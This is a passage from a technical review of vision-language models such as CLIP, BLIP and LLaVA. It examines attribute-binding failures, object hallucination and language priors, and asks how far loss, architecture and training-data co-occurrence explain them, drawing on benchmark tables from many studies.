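Some evidence suggests that the models encode the altered detail but override it with the typical answer. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95% of the time. Those encoders must come from models other than the five they tested, whose encoders are not public. Removing the background from the pictures, which left the altered detail in place but took away some cues to what such pictures usually show, raised the five models' accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of typical answers from 76% to 35%. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) used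 four of the same kinds of picture and found that flipping the image and renaming the object improved accuracy in all 14 models tested.

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added worked examples to the prompt. Each was another picture with its correct answer, such as a five-legged dog labelled "5". If a few examples correct a model's errors, the model probably already had the ability to do the task. Where possible, the team balanced the examples so that each answer was equally common and typical pictures appeared alongside altered ones.

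With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model improved by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures but only 2.9 points on typical ones. This suggests that the examples did more than teach it the answer format, which should have helped about equally on both. On counting alone, accuracy rose 29.4 points for altered animals but fell 6.3 points for normal ones, so part of that gain may come from a new tendency to expect unusual numbers of legs. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions improved less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures. Overriding therefore explains the errors of large models better than those of small ones.

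Vo and colleagues had found that examples of altered animals did not help, and that the output of some reasoning models included doubts about whether the examples were valid. But Wang and colleagues found gains in all five model families they compared, from 9.7 to 30.3 points on typical and altered pictures combined. The two groups tested different models with different prompts, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

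For colour, the typical answer seems much weaker. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured pictures of 575 everyday objects, producing blue strawberries, for example. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each:

| Question | Object in its usual colour | Object in an unusual colour |
|---|---|---|
| "What color is this strawberry?" | 82–87% correct | 82–84% correct |
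| "What color are most strawberries?" | 84–87% correct | 38–47% correct |

The unusual colour lowered accuracy by at most four points when the question was about the object in the picture. The remaining errors were typically confusions between similar colours, such as gold and orange. The models had more trouble with the question about strawberries in general, because they often answered with the colour in the picture. This is the opposite of a language-prior error, because a single image overrode what the model had learned about the category.

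Some of the prior towards typical colours remained. Golovanevsky and colleagues converted the intermediate states of one model, LLaVA-NeXT, into word probabilities. Even when the question was about "this" object, the probability of the typical colour rose slightly in the later layers, although the colour in the picture already had a higher probability.

Two differences probably explain why colour was so much easier than counting. The recoloured objects stood on white backgrounds, without the surroundings that Vo and colleagues found encourage typical answers. A colour also usually covers most of an object, so it provides stronger evidence than a small detail such as an extra leg or stripe. The prior can still affect answers about colour in more natural scenes. When Wang and colleagues showed the largest Qwen3-VL model animals in unusual colours, the worked examples raised its accuracy by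 18.9 points, so without them it must have been wrong about at least 18.9% of the animals.

These results support the earlier predictions that a captioning model shown a single green lemon will output "green" if the colour is clearly visible, and more often "yellow" if it is hard to see.

### BLIP's preference for common texts

Lin and colleagues compared BLIP's three heads on nine benchmarks. They used the captioning head to score each text by the average likelihood of its words, first with the language prior and then with it removed.

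The table gives the percentage of images for which each head chose the right caption. VL-CheckList and Crepe are two more benchmarks with altered captions. The last column gives BLIP's score when it receives noise instead of the image and has only the prior to rely on.

| Test (chance level) | Contrastive | Matching | Captioning | Captioning, prior removed | Prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
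| ARO, relations (50%) | 63.1 | 58.7 | 89.1 | 68.1 | 87.6 |
| ARO, attributes (50%) | 81.6 | 90.3 | 95.3 | 87.9 | 80.7 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped (50%) | 73.8 | 81.3 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced (50%) | 85.8 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 83.2 | 75.9 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes (50%) | 80.3 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 58.7 |
| Crepe, swapped (17%) | 17.7 | 20.7 | 78.1 | 28.3 | 69.7 |

The captioning head scores highest in every row but one, often because the wrong captions are unlikely sentences. On ARO's relations and Crepe's swaps, the language prior alone, without the image, does nearly as well as the captioning head does with it.

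The captioning head keeps part of its lead over the contrastive head after the correction. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, it still scores 85.5%, against 81.3% for the matching head and 73.8% for the contrastive head. On ARO's attributes, it falls slightly behind the matching head but stays ahead of the contrastive head. This suggests that it uses the image better than the contrastive head does to work out which attribute or relation belongs where, unless the noise images captured only part of the prior.

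The captioning head does badly when the wrong texts are ordinary captions of other images. When it has to pick an image's caption from thousands on COCO, its first choice is right only 19.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the matching head. But when it has to find the image for a given caption, it does as well as the matching head (55.6% against 54.8%). The prior can't affect that choice, just as it can't affect Winoground's image score. The head evidently extracts enough information from the images, but makes mistakes when it compares a common text with a rare one.

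Lin and colleagues give the example of a picture of people posing in a kitchen. A caption that has them cooking is the more likely text, so the prior favours it even though it is false. To correct this, they divide the likelihood by an adjustable power of the prior:

score(T, I) = P(T | I) / P(T)^α

Setting α to 0 keeps the prior, and setting it to 1 divides the prior out completely. Values in between suit tests where common texts are correct more often than rare ones, but by a smaller margin than in the training data.

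The correction requires an estimate of P(T), which is the average of P(T | I) over many images:

P(T) ≈ (1/n) · Σₖ P(T | Iₖ)

Lin and colleagues found that a few images of random noise can work as well as images from the training set. On Winoground, with α set to its best value, three noise images gave a text score of 36.0%, compared with 35.2% for 1,000 training images.

The next table shows how often the right text ranked first on three other tests. For ImageNet, the texts were the names of its 1,000 classes. The researchers tuned α on separate data.

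| Test | Matching | Captioning, α = 0 | Captioning, α = 1 | Captioning, tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 71.9% | 19.7% | 46.2% | 48.0% (α = 0.82) |
| Flickr30k | 88.8% | 34.6% | 58.7% | 63.6% (α = 0.72) |
| ImageNet | 37.4% | 18.6% | 36.2% | 40.0% (α = 0.67) |

The gains on COCO and Flickr30k depend on a better estimate of the prior, which Lin and colleagues obtained by averaging over the test images. With three noise images instead and α = 1, accuracy rose only to 24.4% on COCO and fell to 27.8% on Flickr30k. Tuning α raised accuracy to 40.4% and 48.5%, which recovered much of the difference. Noise images are therefore a weak substitute for test images when there are thousands of captions to choose from.

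The preference for common texts is also stronger than the training data justifies. Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on 5,000 image-text pairs from its training set, where texts are as common as they were in training. The likelihood should therefore be the best possible score, and dividing it by the prior should lower accuracy. But the captioning head found the right text only 25.1% of the time, and dividing by the prior with α = 0.73 raised this to 54.1%.

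They describe the excess by assuming that the model's likelihood is the true one multiplied by an extra power of the prior:

P(model)(T | I) = P(T | I) · P(T)^β

On training data, the best α is then β / (1 + β). A best α of 0.73 implies a β of about 2.7, which would mean that the prior counts almost four times as much as it should. This figure is very rough, because the best α ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 depending on the number of pairs, which corresponds to a β between 1.2 and 5.3. Averaging over the words may also contribute, since it favours long captions made of predictable phrases. That effect comes from the score rather than from what BLIP learned.

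### Objects that usually appear together

A captioning model can also name something that is absent because it often accompanies what the picture does show. Dai and colleagues used CHAIR to measure how often captions mention absent objects, after fine-tuning on COCO captions. They tested BLIP and OFA on COCO and on NoCaps, a set of photographs with many kinds of object that COCO does not cover:

| Model | Absent objects, COCO | Captions with an absent object, COCO | Absent objects, NoCaps | Captions with an absent object, NoCaps |
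|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP Large | 4.7% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| OFA Large | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 10.2% |

The two models are practically equal, even though OFA has a CAB score of 0.111 and BLIP's captioning head has one of 0.516. Naming the right colour for a lemon and not mentioning an absent fork therefore seem to be largely separate abilities. The shared fine-tuning may also have reduced earlier differences between the models, and Yamada and colleagues' colour test may have used other versions of both.

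One example from Dai and colleagues looks like a learned association. OFA first described a picture as "a dresser with a bunch of drawers on it". After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded captions for resembling human ones, its caption also included a mirror on top of the dresser. The picture had no mirror, but dressers often have one.

On NoCaps, this extra training raised the share of OFA's captions that mention an object not in the image from 10.2% to 12.4%. For VinVL, an older captioning model, the share rose from 21.2% to 32.1%. The training rewards plausible guesses that often match what people write, so a model can learn to make these errors after its original training.

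### Which loss affects absent objects?

To compare training objectives, Dai and colleagues built a captioning model from CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder and a text decoder based on BERT. They added different losses during pretraining, then fine-tuned every version on COCO captions. Most versions used CC3M, which contains three million web images with text. One used the short descriptions in Visual Genome, each covering a single aspect of an image.

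| Losses in the added pretraining | Captions with an absent object, COCO | Same, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 33.5% |
| Contrastive | 11.7% | 33.8% |
| Contrastive, comparing words with image patches | 11.3% | 32.9% |
| The same, plus matching with hard false pairs | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| Captioning | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Captioning, on Visual Genome | 9.8% | 13.9% |
| Captioning and masked objects | 9.0% | 13.1% |

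Dai and colleagues conclude that the captioning loss influences these errors most. It reduced them, while the contrastive and matching losses made almost no difference. This result doesn't support the idea that training on captions makes a model invent objects.

However, this comparison of the objectives is unfair. CLIP's encoder had already been trained on 400 million pairs with the contrastive loss, so another three million were unlikely to change it much. Only the captioning loss trained the decoder before fine-tuning. Without that training, the decoder learned to describe images from COCO alone, which would explain its poor results on the unfamiliar objects in NoCaps. On COCO itself, training with the captioning loss on CC3M lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point.

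Training on the Visual Genome descriptions also led the model to mention fewer objects per caption, by 0.08 on COCO and 0.24 on NoCaps. Some of the improvement in CHAIR scores may therefore come from the model saying less.

The last row of the table includes object-masked language modelling, a loss that Dai and colleagues designed for this problem. It hides every caption word that names an object in the picture, and the model has to fill in the gaps. For "a fork beside a plate", the model has to recover both "fork" and "plate". Adding this loss to captioning on CC3M reduced the share of COCO captions that mentioned an absent object from 10.9% to 9.0%, a relative reduction of 17.4%. Hiding a random 15% of the words instead gave a relative reduction of only 1.7%.

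Dai and colleagues suspect that the loss teaches the model to name only objects visible in the image. A more specific explanation may be that the loss hides words like "fork" and "plate" together. If only "fork" is hidden, the model can guess it from "plate", so training rewards the kind of association that causes errors. When both words are hidden, the model has to rely more on the image.

Finer image features also reduced the share of COCO captions that mentioned an object not in the image. The share fell from 17.9% to 14.7% when the CLIP encoder used patches of 16 × 16 pixels instead of 32 × 32, with no increase in model size. This fits the evidence from blurred pictures that associations matter more when the visual information is poor.

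### Newer models and missing objects

More recent models still report objects that a scene would usually contain. Vo and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Ye-Bin and colleagues removed common objects from their usual scenes, and models often answered that the objects were still there. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 correctly answered 97.1% of questions about whether objects were present in ordinary pictures, but only 57.7% for altered ones. In 36.5% of the altered cases, it gave the answer that would fit a typical scene. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 36.2% of them, and the two Qwen3-VL models tested did so in 23.1% and 62.1%.

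Some of these errors may come from a general tendency to answer "yes", as in LLaVA's results on POPE. Vankadaru and DuTell found that three LLaVA models lost 22 to 37 points of accuracy on yes-or-no questions about photographs when the image contradicted the answer they gave without seeing it. That answer was mostly a default "yes" or "no" rather than one based on knowledge about the object.

Models can also pick up a misleading association from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or lines per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the five models gave the correct number 22% of the time and the number that fit the pattern 43% of the time. The grids were new, so the models can't have learned typical values for them in training. As with CLIP and the lemon, the object's surroundings influenced the answer.

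### The same kind of error without a picture

Language models make a related error with text alone. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, studied semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant concept in the prompt influences the answer. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow may say he works as a school bus driver, possibly because it is building a profile of him, however far-fetched.

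To test this, the researchers linked the concept to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They checked whether the model's answer was closer in meaning to "koalas" than its answer to the second sentence alone. If the concept had no influence, this would happen half the time. It happened more often in all nine models, and in four of them the effect was stronger when the two sentences were about different people. The effect evidently doesn't depend on a link between the concept and the person the model is asked about.

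Chen and colleagues found the same with gender. When a prompt mentioned that someone had walked past a place or thing stereotypically associated with women, such as a cosmetics store, the share of answers that the person was female rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across both male and female concepts, mentioning something nearby had 73% of the effect of saying that the person engaged with it, for instance by shopping at the store.

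This resembles CLIP's error in that a concept belonging to one thing affects the answer about another, but it is a weaker failure. The prompts don't specify what Michael eats or whether the passer-by is a woman, so there is no correct answer to override, whereas the lemon in CLIP's picture is visibly yellow. Eight of the nine models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The finding still matters for models such as BLIP-2 with FlanT5, in which a language model writes the answer, because some of that system's swapped colours could arise in the language model instead of the image encoder. Researchers could check by describing the scene in words, such as "a red lemon beside a green eggplant", and asking the language model alone for the lemon's colour.

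## Is the loss responsible, or the way image and text are combined?

CLIP and the captioning models differ in loss, architecture and training data. Four research groups have each kept one part of the set-up the same: the training data, the image encoder, both of CLIP's encoders, or the text encoder.

### The same billion image-text pairs

Tschannen and colleagues trained captioning and contrastive models from scratch on the same billion web images and their English texts, for up to nine passes through the data. Both used the same type of image encoder. The contrastive models added a text encoder of equal size, while the captioning models added a decoder with cross-attention and half as many layers. At the smaller of the two main sizes, the contrastive model had 197 million parameters and the captioning model had 192 million, and their computing times per example were within about 2% of each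 other.

| Test | Captioning | Contrastive | Captioning model trained without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 84.0% | 63.2% | – |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 88.2% | 82.0% | – |
| SugarCrepe, added | 98.9% | 81.9% | – |
| ARO, attributes | 88.9% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| ARO, relations | 86.6% | 39.7% | 86.2% |
| ARO, reordered Flickr30k captions | 99.1% | 45.5% | 98.8% |

The captioning model did better on every test, but on ARO the images contributed little to its accuracy. They raised it by 5.2 points on attributes and by less than half a point on relations and word order. The contrastive model was also a weak baseline: OpenAI's CLIP, trained on different data, scored 62.7% on attributes and 58.7% on relations.

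The SugarCrepe result is harder to judge. Tschannen and colleagues took it as strong evidence that captioning teaches something contrastive training misses, believing that a blind model does no better than chance on this benchmark. Udandarao and colleagues later found that a captioning model trained only on text got 76.7% of the swapped attributes right. Much of the 21-point lead on swaps could therefore come from the language prior, but probably not all of it, because BLIP's captioning head stayed 12 points ahead of its contrastive head on swaps after Lin and colleagues removed the prior.

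One variant bears on whether guessing from earlier words harms binding. For 75% of the training examples, Tschannen and colleagues hid the whole caption, so the decoder had to predict every word from the image alone and could not guess "yellow" from "lemon". This improved the image encoder for classification but brought no visible gain in binding. The model scored 83.1% on SugarCrepe's swaps and 85.7% on ARO's attributes, slightly below the ordinary captioning model.

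In all these comparisons, the loss and the architecture changed together, because only the captioning models had cross-attention. To come closer to separating the two, the team froze each image encoder and trained a new decoder of the same design on top of it. The captioning encoder scored 68.2% on VQA-v2 and the contrastive one 66.7%. On GQA, another set of questions about photographs, they scored 55.0% and 54.8%. The difference was large only on questions about text in the picture, where the captioning encoder scored 62.2% and the contrastive one 56.5%.

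The encoder's training loss therefore made little difference on most questions when both encoders had the same decoder. The parallel-prediction encoder had a larger advantage when the decoder was a frozen language model and only the cross-attention could adapt. This suggests that captioning leaves visual information in a form that a language model can use more easily. Brown and colleagues also found that contrastive and captioning encoders did about equally well, but they continued to train the encoders during multimodal training, which could have erased earlier differences. Neither experiment tested binding separately.

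### Captioning in any order, and both losses together

*Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning* (Feng, Wei and Owens, 2025) repeated the comparison with about ten million pairs and added a third kind of model. Masked diffusion captioning hides a random share of the caption's words, between half and all, and the model fills the gaps using the image and the remaining words on either side, rather than working from left to right. All three models had the same image encoder design and training settings, and the contrastive model's text encoder matched the captioning decoders in size.

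| Test | Contrastive | Left-to-right captioning | Masked diffusion captioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 61.3% | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 72.8% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 59.7% | 76.0% | 81.2% |
| ARO, relations | 53.6% | 82.7% | 84.6% |

The captioning models' advantage over contrastive training evidently doesn't depend on predicting words in order. Both models predict individual words and use cross-attention, and either feature could be the cause. The language prior could also explain much of the lead, since the left-to-right model's 76.9% on swaps is no better than the score of Udandarao and colleagues' text-only model on swapped attributes.

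The scoring method also affected the results. The masked diffusion figures come from revealing the words one at a time, starting with the position where the model is most confident. When Feng and colleagues instead estimated the caption's likelihood from random gaps, the same model's score on swaps fell from 78.5% to 75.2%, below that of the left-to-right model.

Some other models, such as SigLIP 2, combine the two losses, learning to generate captions as well as to match images with texts. If the captioning loss taught the image encoder to bind in a way that a simple comparison of vectors could use, such a model should do well even as a dual encoder. *CompoSET* (2026), a benchmark that makes one controlled change to a scene at a time, found that every dual encoder it tested, including SigLIP 2, scored at or below chance. Binding failed even where the models could still detect the objects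 and attributes. SigLIP 2's result agrees with the high CAB score of BLIP's contrastive head, whose image encoder had also learned from captions. Leading generative models did better on *CompoSET*, but only when they judged each candidate separately.

The effect of the loss can also depend on which part of the image it applies to. *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026) compared encoders for chest X-rays and found captioning better than contrastive training on most tasks when both losses applied to the whole image, but the ranking changed with the spatial scale. Reading X-rays doesn't test binding, but the result is a reason not to treat either contrastive or captioning training as one uniform method.

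### The same frozen image encoder

In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) kept CLIP's image encoder and changed what came after it. LLaVA-1.5 passes the encoder's 576 patch vectors through a small network to a language model, and its developers kept the encoder frozen throughout training. Any difference between LLaVA and CLIP must therefore arise after the image is encoded.

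Their main test was What'sUp, which uses pairs of nearly identical photographs showing two objects in different positions, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. A pair counts as correct only if the model picks the right caption for both photographs, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. CLIP's score for each caption was the usual similarity between the image and caption vectors. LLaVA's score was its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the caption matched the picture.

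On one left/right set, CLIP was right about 49.0% of the single photographs but only 1.9% of the pairs. These scores mean that it almost always preferred the same caption for both photographs in a pair, so it was right about exactly one of them. LLaVA got 93.2% of the pairs right. A language prior can't explain LLaVA's score, because a model that ignored the picture would get zero, as it would on Winoground's text score.

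Li and colleagues then changed one component at a time. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each version got right on the four parts of What'sUp:

| Version | Left/right, set A | On/under, set A | Left/right, set B | Front/behind, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| CLIP with patch vectors and their positions | 22.3 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 52.9 |
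| LLaVA, the team's own training run | 68.9 | 52.4 | 78.4 | 72.5 |
| The same, given one summary vector per image | 8.7 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA retrained contrastively | 95.1 | 35.9 | 100 | 22.5 |
| The same, without a question beside the image | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Training data did not explain the gap. Fine-tuning CLIP's text side on LLaVA's data left CLIP at 1.9% on the first set, and adding captions with "left" and "right" swapped brought it to 1.0%. However, the team lacked the computing power to train from scratch or use larger batches, so more extensive training might still help. A stronger text encoder, converted from a language model, did not bring CLIP above chance either.

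The version of LLaVA with one summary vector had a large language model and was trained with the usual next-word loss, but its only image input was the vector that CLIP uses for its own comparisons. It did about as badly as CLIP, so a captioning-style loss is evidently not enough when the language model receives the image as a single vector.

The reverse experiment kept LLaVA's architecture and replaced the loss. Li and colleagues converted it into a model that compares vectors, as follows:

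1. LLaVA processes the image together with a question about it, and its final internal vector becomes the image vector.
2. It processes each caption separately, and its final vector becomes the text vector.
3. Contrastive training on batches of 256 pairs brings matching vectors together, while CLIP's image encoder stays frozen.
4. At test time, the model picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity.

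This version got 95.1% of the left/right pairs correct, slightly more than the original. The team concludes that neither generating text nor fine-tuning with an autoregressive loss is necessary for fine-grained visual reasoning. This is too strong a claim about learning, because LLaVA had already been trained autoregressively, first on text and then on images with text. The experiment shows that the ability can survive contrastive retraining and scoring by comparing vectors, but not that contrastive training could have produced it. The retrained model was also much worse than the original on two of the four parts, and below chance at telling whether one object was in front of or behind another.

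Taking the question away from the image reduced the score to zero. CLIP encodes a picture without using any text, so one vector must serve for every possible caption. With the question included, the network can give more weight to the relevant patches. In the earlier example with invented vectors, the vector for the picture of the lemon and eggplant had to point halfway between the two fruits, which made "purple lemon" the best match. A question about the lemon would let that vector point towards yellow alone.

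This model therefore uses a contrastive loss but isn't a dual encoder in the usual sense, because text affects the image vector. The task it solved was also spatial, so the result may not carry over to colours. On Winoground, which mixes several kinds of relation, LLaVA's advantage over CLIP was much smaller, at 39.8% against 27.8% of pairs.

### Is the binding lost in the comparison?

Koishigarina and colleagues left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. Because their classifiers could identify each object's colour from either the image vector or the text vector, they attribute CLIP's failure to how it compares the two.

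To test whether the image vector holds more than a list of concepts, they used a search task with pictures of many green spheres and red cubes. Half the pictures also contained one red sphere, which adds no new colour or shape and so wouldn't change a list of concepts. A linear classifier detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes with up to 35 objects. When CLIP itself had to choose between a caption that mentioned the red sphere and one that didn't, it did no better than chance. The information is harder to read in crowded pictures, with accuracy at naming each object's colour falling from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

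If the two encoders merely store the same binding in different ways, a simple translation between them should help. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied every text vector by one matrix A before comparing it with the image:

score(I, T) = image(I) · A text(T)

They initialized A as the identity matrix, which leaves CLIP unchanged, and trained only A with the contrastive loss. In one version, each batch also included captions with the attributes or nouns swapped. The next table shows how often the model preferred the true caption to the altered one (chance is 50%). The first two rows use combinations that did not occur in training.

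| Test | CLIP | Matrix trained on ordinary captions | Matrix trained with altered captions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coloured shapes | 58% | 95% | 95% |
| Two coloured animals | 50% | 90% | 94% |
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 64% | 69% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 62% | 69% | 74% |

A linear transformation recovered nearly all the binding on the artificial pictures, so a dual encoder with a contrastive loss can bind colours to objects without cross-attention or captioning. The gains on photographs were much smaller, perhaps because one matrix can't correct every mismatch or because everyday captions seldom state attributes so clearly.

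The middle column supports the view that the choice of wrong captions matters. With three shapes and eight colours, only 192 combinations of two objects are possible, so an ordinary batch already contains many captions that share words, and the model has to learn binding to tell them apart. The ordinary captions for ARO and SugarCrepe came from COCO and were rarely so similar. Training on them alone improved ARO's attribute score by only one point.

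Koishigarina and colleagues also object to tests like the one with the lemon, because a false text that names only one object can still fit the whole picture better than the true text. BLIP's matching head succeeds on captions that name both objects, which supports this objection. But CLIP still performs at chance, 50%, when both captions describe the complete scene, so the one-object wording may explain only the further drop to 1%.

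### What does the half-image test show?

Yamada and colleagues had inferred from their half-image test that CLIP has no separate representation of each object. When the fruits had unnatural colours, accuracy at naming the left fruit's colour fell from 43% with all patches to 13% with only the left-hand patches. This was a larger drop than with natural colours, and it left accuracy below the 20% expected from random answers.

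But the left-hand patches may contain the colour in a form that CLIP's text vectors don't match. LLaVA's results support this, since its language model uses patch vectors from a frozen CLIP encoder to identify which object is where. However, LLaVA receives all the patches, so it could be using information that has spread to other parts of the picture. A classifier trained only on the left-hand patches would show whether they contain the colour.

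The two findings about what CLIP's encoders retain may also differ because they come from different tasks. A linear classifier could recover colours from the single image vector, but a language model given one summary vector per image failed to tell left from right. Position may be harder to extract from one vector than colour. It may still be present, since Koishigarina and colleagues report that training their matrix on spatial captions improved CLIP's performance on a spatial test.

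Access to patches does not guarantee binding either. In 2024, Campbell and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on the search for an odd coloured shape. Koishigarina and colleagues report that it did poorly, although the classifiers show that CLIP's image vector contains the necessary information. A generative model can therefore also fail to use information from its image encoder.

### Can a dual encoder bind in principle?

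*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) gives a theoretical account that fits the linear correction. Lo reformulates the requirements that Kang and colleagues had called impossible to meet, and proves that suitable vectors exist. As few as 2k dimensions can be enough for scenes with k objects, far fewer than CLIP's 512 or more. An impossibility proof therefore needs some further assumption about how the encoders build their vectors.

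The more important theorem for this question concerns the loss. Take a model that binds correctly and replace its score for each caption with the average over all captions that contain the same words. The resulting model ignores which attribute belongs to which object. For a contrastive loss that compares one true caption with one wrong caption, the extra loss from ignoring binding is at most

(π + π₀) · log 2 + e^−(Δ − 2R)

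Here π is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and π₀ is the chance that an ordinary wrong caption contains exactly the same words as the true one. Δ is the smallest margin by which the model scores the true caption above captions with different words, and R is the largest difference between its scores for captions with the same words. The last term becomes negligible when unrelated captions are easy to reject.

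When swapped captions are also rare, learning to bind can hardly reduce the loss, which agrees with the earlier rough calculation for CLIP's batches. Reversing every binding raises the loss only slightly, by about π times the average margin by which the model prefers true captions to swapped ones. If training contains almost no swaps, a small bias from another source, such as the overlap between "purple" and "eggplant", could push a model below chance.

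The theorem applies to every way of scoring an image against a text, including cross-attention. A model that processed image and text together would still gain almost nothing from binding if it had to reject only unrelated captions. This qualifies the idea that CLIP's architecture is to blame. Joint processing may make binding easier to use, but the loss still has to reward it.

Lo also measured how far the text encoders of 18 dual encoders separate a caption from its swapped version. There is a maximum possible distance if both captions must stay close to a plain list of their words. All 18 models reached only about 25% to 35% of that maximum, so they could separate the two captions more without moving either further from the list. NegCLIP, the version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned with swapped captions, had the highest percentage. There may be other ways to strengthen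 the incentive, since *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports better attribute binding from a contrastive method that doesn't use swapped captions.

### The same text encoder with a different score

Fathi and colleagues kept the text encoder the same when they compared OpenCLIP with Stable Diffusion 2. The diffusion model's CAB score was lower on natural colours (0.714 against 0.878) but almost the same on unnatural ones (0.362 against 0.371).

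The diffusion model's advantage was therefore limited to fruit with typical colours. Without the usual link between fruit and colour, a dual encoder did just as well, even though it has no cross-attention. OpenCLIP also chose the right unnatural colour much more often than the wrong one (61.9% to 36.1%), a difference far too large to be chance with 669 pictures. The original CLIP had shown no such preference. The improvement may come from OpenCLIP's larger encoder or different training data, but it may also come from the new pictures and the sentence, which took the form "a red lemon and another object".

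The pattern was less clear for the five kinds of attribute that Fathi and colleagues added:

| Attribute | OpenCLIP, correct | OpenCLIP, swapped | Diffusion, correct | Diffusion, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic part | 9.5% | 60.2% | 11.2% | 16.0% |
| Material | 25.9% | 44.5% | 7.9% | 15.6% |
| Shape | 38.2% | 61.9% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| Size | 33.8% | 66.2% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Temperature | 25.8% | 74.2% | 48.7% | 51.3% |

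The diffusion model also did poorly in categories other than material. For parts, it was ahead by less than two points and usually named something that belonged to neither object. On size and temperature, its answers were split almost evenly between right and swapped. In those categories, it avoided OpenCLIP's bias toward the wrong answer but gave no evidence that it could find the right one.

The diffusion model's images show how binding can fail despite cross-attention. Fathi and colleagues had the model reconstruct a scene with a table and a round clock from the text "a square table and another object". Square forms appeared on the clock, while the table changed little. Without the word "square", the clock stayed round. Cross-attention let the word change particular parts of the image, but the word changed the wrong object. The newer Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture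 and training objective, still had a CAB score of 0.636 on colours.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the two models also differ in how they process images and how they choose an answer. Contrastive training of the text encoder cannot by itself explain the difference in their results, because both models use the same one.

### How much can the loss explain?

The way a finished model combines image and text can matter more than the loss. With the same frozen image encoder, LLaVA could tell left from right under either loss if it could use the patches and had a question to guide it, but it failed under the next-word loss when it received only one vector per image. Together, the four designs are evidence against a simple division in which contrastive models swap attributes and captioning models bind them.

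However, joint processing is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct binding. A single matrix was enough to make CLIP bind the colours of simple shapes, while Stable Diffusion, which uses cross-attention, still swapped the colours of natural fruit. The loss appears to matter mainly because it affects how much training rewards binding.

None of these studies tested a captioning model on images of two fruits in unnatural colours, or trained all four combinations of loss and architecture from scratch on the same data. The two missing cases are a model with cross-attention that learns only to reject ordinary wrong captions, and a captioning model that receives each image as a single vector. Of these two, the captioning model should be better at naming the colour of a red lemon beside a green eggplant if the loss is mainly responsible, and the model with cross-attention should be better if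 the way image and text are combined matters more.

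## How much comes from the training data and from model size?

A model learns its associations from its training data, whichever loss it uses. If a model calls the lemon purple because "eggplant" and "purple" often occur together in the training captions, then counting such word pairs should help predict these errors. A larger model might also rely less on these associations.

### Word pairs in the training captions

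Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. They reduced words to their dictionary forms, dropped ones like "the", and kept the 21,718 that occurred more than 10,000 times. For each pair of words, they calculated the PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

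As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 captions contain "lemon", 100 contain "yellow" and 20 contain both. Chance alone would produce 5 captions with both words. The actual count is four times that, so the PMI is log 4, or 1.39. A simple count of shared captions would mostly reflect how common each word is, and PMI corrects for this.

Qu and Xie then chose 200,000 pairs, each made up of an ImageNet class and another word. For each pair, a language model wrote a sentence containing both words, and an image generator turned it into a picture. They used these pictures to test whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet class. For example, the model recognised a music speaker with a cable wrapped around it but misclassified a speaker topped with melted butter as a joystick.

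Accuracy rose with PMI (correlation 0.97). CLIP was right 14 percentage points more often on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest.

PMI predicts CLIP's average accuracy very well, but it is a weak predictor of whether CLIP will get a particular picture right. CLIP is either right or wrong about a single picture, so the correlation of 0.97 must come from averages over groups of pictures. If PMI followed a bell curve and accuracy rose steadily with it, a 14-point gap would mean a correlation of only about 0.07 across individual pictures.

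The image generator could also explain part of the gap, because it learned from its own data and may draw a speaker less clearly when the sentence also mentions butter. To check the effect on real photographs, Qu and Xie pasted a picture of another object, at most a tenth of the original's size, at a random place in ImageNet photographs. The correlation was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points. Poor drawing can't explain this result, because the photographs of the main object were real.

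Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs reduced the gap on new ones from 10 points to 1, but barely changed the correlation on the generated pictures. CLIP may simply have learned to ignore small pasted objects.

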